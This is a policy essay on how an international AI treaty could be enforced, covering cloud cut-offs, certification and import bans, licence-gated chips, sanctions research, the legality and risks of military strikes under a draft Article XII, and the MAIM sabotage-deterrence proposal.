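A cloud provider can end a prohibited training run on its servers within minutes. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Microsoft restored the service soon after Nayara went to court. But a provider may struggle to know whom to cut off, because a customer can split a run between providers or hide behind shell companies. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that only two would require companies that rent out chips to verify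 their customers' identities.

The MIRI draft lets non-parties rent chips in member countries as long as inspectors monitor the chips' use. Scher and colleagues suggest that the parties could go further and bar non-parties from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. Monitored access may be more valuable than a ban, because a country that can rent chips under supervision has less reason to build its own data centres, and the parties can threaten to withdraw access later.

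An import ban uses access to markets in the same way. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed the certification scheme that Scholefield and colleagues later described. The scheme would restrict imports that used AI from an uncertified country anywhere in their supply chains, and sales of AI hardware to that country.

Customs officers can see which country a car part came from but not whether its designer used a forbidden model, so certifying countries instead of companies makes the ban much easier to administer. Certifying countries also punishes companies that had nothing to do with the violation, though some of them may press their government to comply.

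Trager and colleagues took part of the idea from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Kida and Paetzold (2021), economists at the International Monetary Fund, found in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* that foreign capital flows into a newly listed country fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP. Banks make most of these cuts on their own because dealing with a listed country becomes riskier. A certificate could work similarly for AI if investors and customers took it seriously, but a large economy could probably ignore a certifier whose members depended on that economy for trade.

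### Chips that need permission

Chips that need permission to keep working would let the parties stop a training run without waiting for markets to react. In one design, the chip's built-in software counts its operations and shuts it down when its licence runs out. A new licence is a digitally signed message, which the chip can check without an internet connection. Several governments could each hold a key, and the chip would accept a licence only if enough of them had signed it.

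Ruritania's 2,000 chips perform about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP a week, so a one-week licence would let the site do almost half a forbidden run before it stopped. A one-day licence would cut this to 7 × 10^22 FLOP, but a lost message or a technical failure would also shut down lawful services sooner.

Who controls the chips depends on how many signatures they need to keep running. If five parties hold keys and all must sign, any one of them can switch off everyone else's AI services by refusing to sign. If three signatures are enough, a single hostile government can't do this, but Ruritania can keep its chips running if three friendly parties sign. By setting the number, the parties would decide in advance how many of them it takes to block a penalty, so they would face the same voting problems as a treaty council.

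The technology isn't ready for this. Scher and colleagues think owners could probably bypass today's remote controls, for example by refusing to update the chip's software. They expect inspectors to need physical access until the tools improve. As of early December 2026, no known AI chip on sale needs approval from several governments, and the millions already in use would have to be replaced or retrofitted.

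Politics may delay it further. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied there were any and argued publicly that its chips should never contain a kill switch, because hackers might use it. A government will be even more suspicious of a switch that its rivals openly admit exists.

At a declared site, the parties could take the much simpler step of cutting the power. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut power to every chip in a building from a single point. A treaty could give inspectors the right to do this, though the host government could still lock them out.

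### How often do sanctions work?

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues examined 204 cases of sanctions between 1914 and 2000 and judged 34 per cent at least partly successful. Sanctions worked about half the time when the demand was modest, such as releasing a prisoner. The rate fell to around 30 per cent when the aim was to weaken a country's military potential or force another major change of policy, aims closer to what an AI treaty would demand.

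Even these figures may be too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) reviewed the 40 cases counted as successes in an earlier version of the same data and accepted only five. He attributed 18 of the rejected cases to military force. Critics thought his standard too strict because sanctions and force often work together, but few scholars would now expect sanctions alone to make a government abandon something it considers vital.

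Counting only the sanctions that governments impose also leaves out the threats that made sanctions unnecessary. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) found that targets often give in before sanctions take effect. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that after the United States made its threat to sanction proliferators credible in the late 1970s, countries that depended on the United States rarely started nuclear weapons programmes. Sanctions usually failed against the countries that went ahead, because those countries either depended very little on the United States or had misjudged its resolve.

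This is good evidence for announcing penalties in advance, in the treaty or in national law. A government that relies on imported chips and knows it would lose them has a strong reason not to build a secret site, but the same penalty probably won't make it stop once it has built one.

Sanctions on the United States or China would be much harder. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions work better against friends than against adversaries, partly because friends trade more with each other and have more to lose. In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 per cent, and China restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets. Both made concessions within weeks. The dispute showed that each can hurt the other, but it was about tariffs, and neither had to give up an AI programme to end it.

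Three much smaller countries could in theory stop the growth of the US AI industry, which depends on processors from Taiwan, memory from South Korea and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. But they would be acting against a major customer, and Taiwan and South Korea also rely on the United States for their defence. Turner reports that Anthropic alone has disclosed about $900 billion in future commitments to buy or lease computing power and infrastructure. Those governments seem unlikely to turn away business on that scale unless they thought the danger was extreme. Even if they did, American laboratories would keep the large stock of chips they already own.

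### What Article XII would permit

The MIRI draft includes force because sanctions may fail or come too late. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the same reasoning, arguing that signatories may need military force against a state determined to press ahead. In a note to its version of the treaty, *If Anyone Builds It* compares the danger of a single superintelligence to that of "a mass thermonuclear exchange".

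Under Article XII, a party may take Protective Actions if it has credible evidence that someone is developing or deploying superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or "imminently intends" to. The target can be a state or a private group, and a state doesn't have to be a party to become a target. The permitted actions include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The article sets these conditions:

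1. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies or when time is short, the party must first try other approaches, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.
2. The party must minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".
3. It may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory, changing a government, extracting resources or pursuing broader military aims.
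4. It must publish a statement at the start, or as soon as security permits, that explains the purpose, identifies the activities and assets it is targeting, and commits it to stop under stated conditions.
5. It must stop when the coalition certifies that the activity has ceased, when the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the chips, or when the acting party itself decides that the threat is over.
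6. The Executive Council reviews every action. If it finds one unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can respond as it would to any other violation.

In return, the other parties promise not to treat an action that meets these conditions as aggression, and not to answer it with reprisals or sanctions. According to MIRI, Article I also requires parties to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to apply the ban on superintelligence to states outside the treaty. A member that closed its airspace to the bombers might therefore be accused of breaking the treaty.

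Several of these conditions would limit the use of force less than they appear to. Every secret training run is urgent, so the exception for cases where time is short could cover most of the cases that matter. The requirement that the target be aiming at superintelligence is also weakened, because *Article II* of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies presumes that unauthorised development above the limits has that aim. Ruritania's model would take 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in all, 8 × 10^23 in the declared run and 1.6 × 10^24 at the secret site. That is less than the training compute for DeepSeek-R1, which people have used since 2025 without disaster, but the secret training could still expose Ruritania to an air strike.

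"Credible evidence" is also a loose standard for such a serious act. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 suspicious sites are conducting forbidden runs, and that an intelligence service flags 90 per cent of the guilty sites and 10 per cent of the innocent ones. It would flag 45 guilty sites and 95 innocent ones, so about two-thirds of the strikes would hit the wrong target. If a second, independent source of the same quality had to flag a site too, about 41 guilty and 10 innocent sites would remain, and about one strike in five would still be a mistake. A refused inspection would be useful extra evidence, but Article XII doesn't require anyone to request an inspection before a strike.

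### Would the strikes be lawful?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". No court or UN body has ruled on whether either exception could cover force used to stop a training run. Future of Citizenship took up this question in *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?* in October 2026.

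Article XII relies on self-defence. Many governments accept that a state may act shortly before an attack. The usual standard comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837. The American secretary of state insisted that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

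A training run doesn't easily meet this standard, because Ruritania may not intend to attack anyone and its model may turn out to be harmless. A UN panel of former ministers and officials concluded in 2004 that a state worried about a more distant threat should take its evidence to the Security Council, because letting one state act alone would invite every other state to do the same.

The best reply is that the *Caroline* standard assumes a defender will get some warning of an attack. If a finished superintelligence could kill everyone before anybody reacted, the last chance to defend against it would be during the training run. That argument has some force, and would have more if most governments came to share MIRI's view of the danger. But it depends on a prediction that experts dispute, and any government could make a similar claim about a rival's new weapon.

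The treaty can't solve this problem by declaring the strikes lawful, because Article 103 of the UN Charter gives the Charter's ban on force priority over other treaties. Article 53 also requires Security Council authorisation before a regional organisation takes enforcement action. A worldwide coalition on AI might not count as a regional organisation, but it would be odd if states could avoid this rule by forming a larger group.

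The parties might argue instead that they had consented to the use of force. A government may invite foreign troops onto its territory, and a few treaties give that permission in advance. The African Union's Constitutive Act of 2000 lets the Union intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The Union's leaders must decide together to intervene, and they have never used the power. In January 2016 they declined to send a force to Burundi without its government's consent.

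The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey each to "take action" alone to restore Cyprus's constitutional order. Turkey cited this right when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military government. Governments disagreed about whether "action" included force. The treaty limited any action to restoring the previous order, much as Article XII forbids annexation and regime change, but the limit had little effect once the troops had landed, and Turkish troops are still in the north of the island.

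Lawyers disagree about whether such advance consent remains valid if the government objects when the troops arrive. Either way, a state that never joined the AI treaty has not consented. Article XII could therefore provide a legal basis for a strike on Ruritania, which is a party, but not for one on its neighbour, which refused to sign.

Any use of force would also have to comply with the law of war, which allows attacks only on military objectives. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, argues that a commercial data centre may become one in some circumstances if it supports military AI. A company training a general-purpose model for sale would be a more doubtful target. According to UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026), drones struck three of Amazon's data centres in the Gulf on 1 March 2026, the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting such sites. Opinio Juris' *AWS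 in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) describes the Iranian strikes as likely war crimes.

### What did force achieve in Iraq and Iran?

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the reactor was under international safeguards. Israel claimed self-defence. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

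The strike destroyed the reactor, and Iraq never rebuilt it. But Braut-Hegghammer (2011) argues in *Revisiting Osirak* that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the attack and that Saddam Hussein set up a secret one afterwards. Inspectors discovered its enrichment work only after the Gulf War. Defenders of the strike reply that Iraq might otherwise have had plutonium by 1991. Nobody can rule that out, although the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium in secret while inspectors and French technicians were visiting it.

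The strikes on Iran in June 2025 did much more damage. Israel attacked many nuclear facilities, and nine days later the United States bombed three sites, including Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, but the Pentagon later estimated one to two years.

The strikes didn't settle the matter for long. The United States began another operation, Epic Fury, in February 2026, and the attacks on Amazon's data centres followed within days. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that there is an escalating pattern in which the United States treats the ban on force as optional. Whether or not that is entirely right, a campaign against a few nuclear sites grew into a regional war in eight months.

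Scher and colleagues also cite Operation Desert Fox, the four-day American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998, as a precedent. The UN's weapons inspectors left just before the bombing and didn't return for almost four years. In both countries, the use of force led inspectors to lose the access they would have needed to find out whether it had worked.

Force has sometimes produced a better result. Syria never rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges around 2010 without killing anyone. But it took years to develop, and Iran soon had far more centrifuges than before.

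A strike on Ruritania would in some ways be easier than these attacks. A data centre is fragile and needs electricity and cooling, and the 2,000 chips would be difficult to replace if the parties had also stopped selling them. But developers save copies of a model throughout training, and Ruritania could move the latest one abroad in 20 minutes. If it had other chips, it could resume the run from that copy. Bombing the site after the run had finished would do little more than deprive Ruritania of some of the chips it needed to use the model.

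### Sabotage without a treaty

States might threaten one another's AI projects regardless of the treaty's terms. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that if one state tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project because they can't risk letting it succeed. The expectation of sabotage should deter states from trying.

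The sabotage would escalate in steps. Rivals would first spy on the project, then interfere with it covertly, for example by having an insider corrupt a training run. They could move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants and, if those failed, to military strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states already have these options, so MAIM needs no treaty or vote. They recommend making the steps clear in advance and building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

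Despite the similar name, MAIM works differently from mutual assured destruction. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and it can wait because its submarines would survive. Under MAIM, the rival has to attack first, before the project succeeds, based on what it knows at the time. If both sides are unsure how advanced the other is, each has a reason to strike early.

Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, doubt that states could see enough of a rival's progress, agree on what should trigger an attack, or rely on the sabotage to succeed. Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, also criticised MAIM's trigger in *Refining MAIM* (2025) and looked for limits that states could observe earlier. Khoja and Hendrycks replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never needed perfect information, since a government may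 hold back if it only suspects its project would be attacked.

That reply is reasonable for a huge American or Chinese project that everyone can see. It doesn't help much with a secret site of 2,000 chips, because a state can't threaten to sabotage something it doesn't know about. Unlike MAIM, a treaty would supply a limit that both sides have agreed on and inspectors who can show that a suspicious site complies with it.

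MAIM also weakens the case for authorising force in the treaty. If the threat of sabotage already exists, a clause authorising sabotage adds little deterrence, at least between great powers.

### Permission or restraint?

A frightened government might attack regardless of what the treaty said, so the limits in Article XII are still a reason to support it. Its supporters can add that force is one of the few measures in the table that could stop a run on ordinary chips at a secret site. If such a run threatened everyone's life, a treaty that ruled out force would be irresponsible.

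The danger of escalation is the hardest objection to answer. The other parties promise not to regard a proper strike as provocation, but that promise would count for very little when the country under attack had minutes to decide whether the missiles were aimed only at a data centre. If that country had nuclear weapons, the strike could cause the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

A more familiar problem is that a party could use AI as a pretext for wider war. The article forbids this, but the United States and China could each block a ruling that it had done so, a protection smaller states would lack. A state that hosted foreign data centres might also be targeted for what a customer had done, as the Gulf states were targeted in a war that was not their own.

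These risks would make it harder to recruit members. The United States is the most important one, and when a reporter asked President Trump in September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, he replied, "Whoever wins AI wins" (Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*). A government with that attitude is unlikely to sign a limit on training, let alone one that allows its rivals to bomb its data centres. It is also odd to try to make AI safer by making war easier. *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (Carayannis and Draper, 2022) starts from the concern that superintelligence would be most dangerous in a world where war is still normal.

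Drafters could remove Article XII's permission to use force, so that no party has to promise in advance to accept an attack, and still keep most of the article's restraints. The treaty could state that it does not change the parties' rights under the UN Charter. It could then require any party considering force to request an inspection first, share its evidence with the technical body, and publish its reasons if it acted. A state that attacked without meeting these requirements would be breaking the treaty even if it claimed self-defence.

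The parties could still consent to less dangerous interference, such as letting inspectors cut the power or letting a chip's licence run out. Those measures would not reach some secret sites, especially in the treaty's first years, when many older chips would still be in use. A government that found such a site might well attack it. It would have to justify the attack under the law that applies today, and other governments would be free to condemn it.
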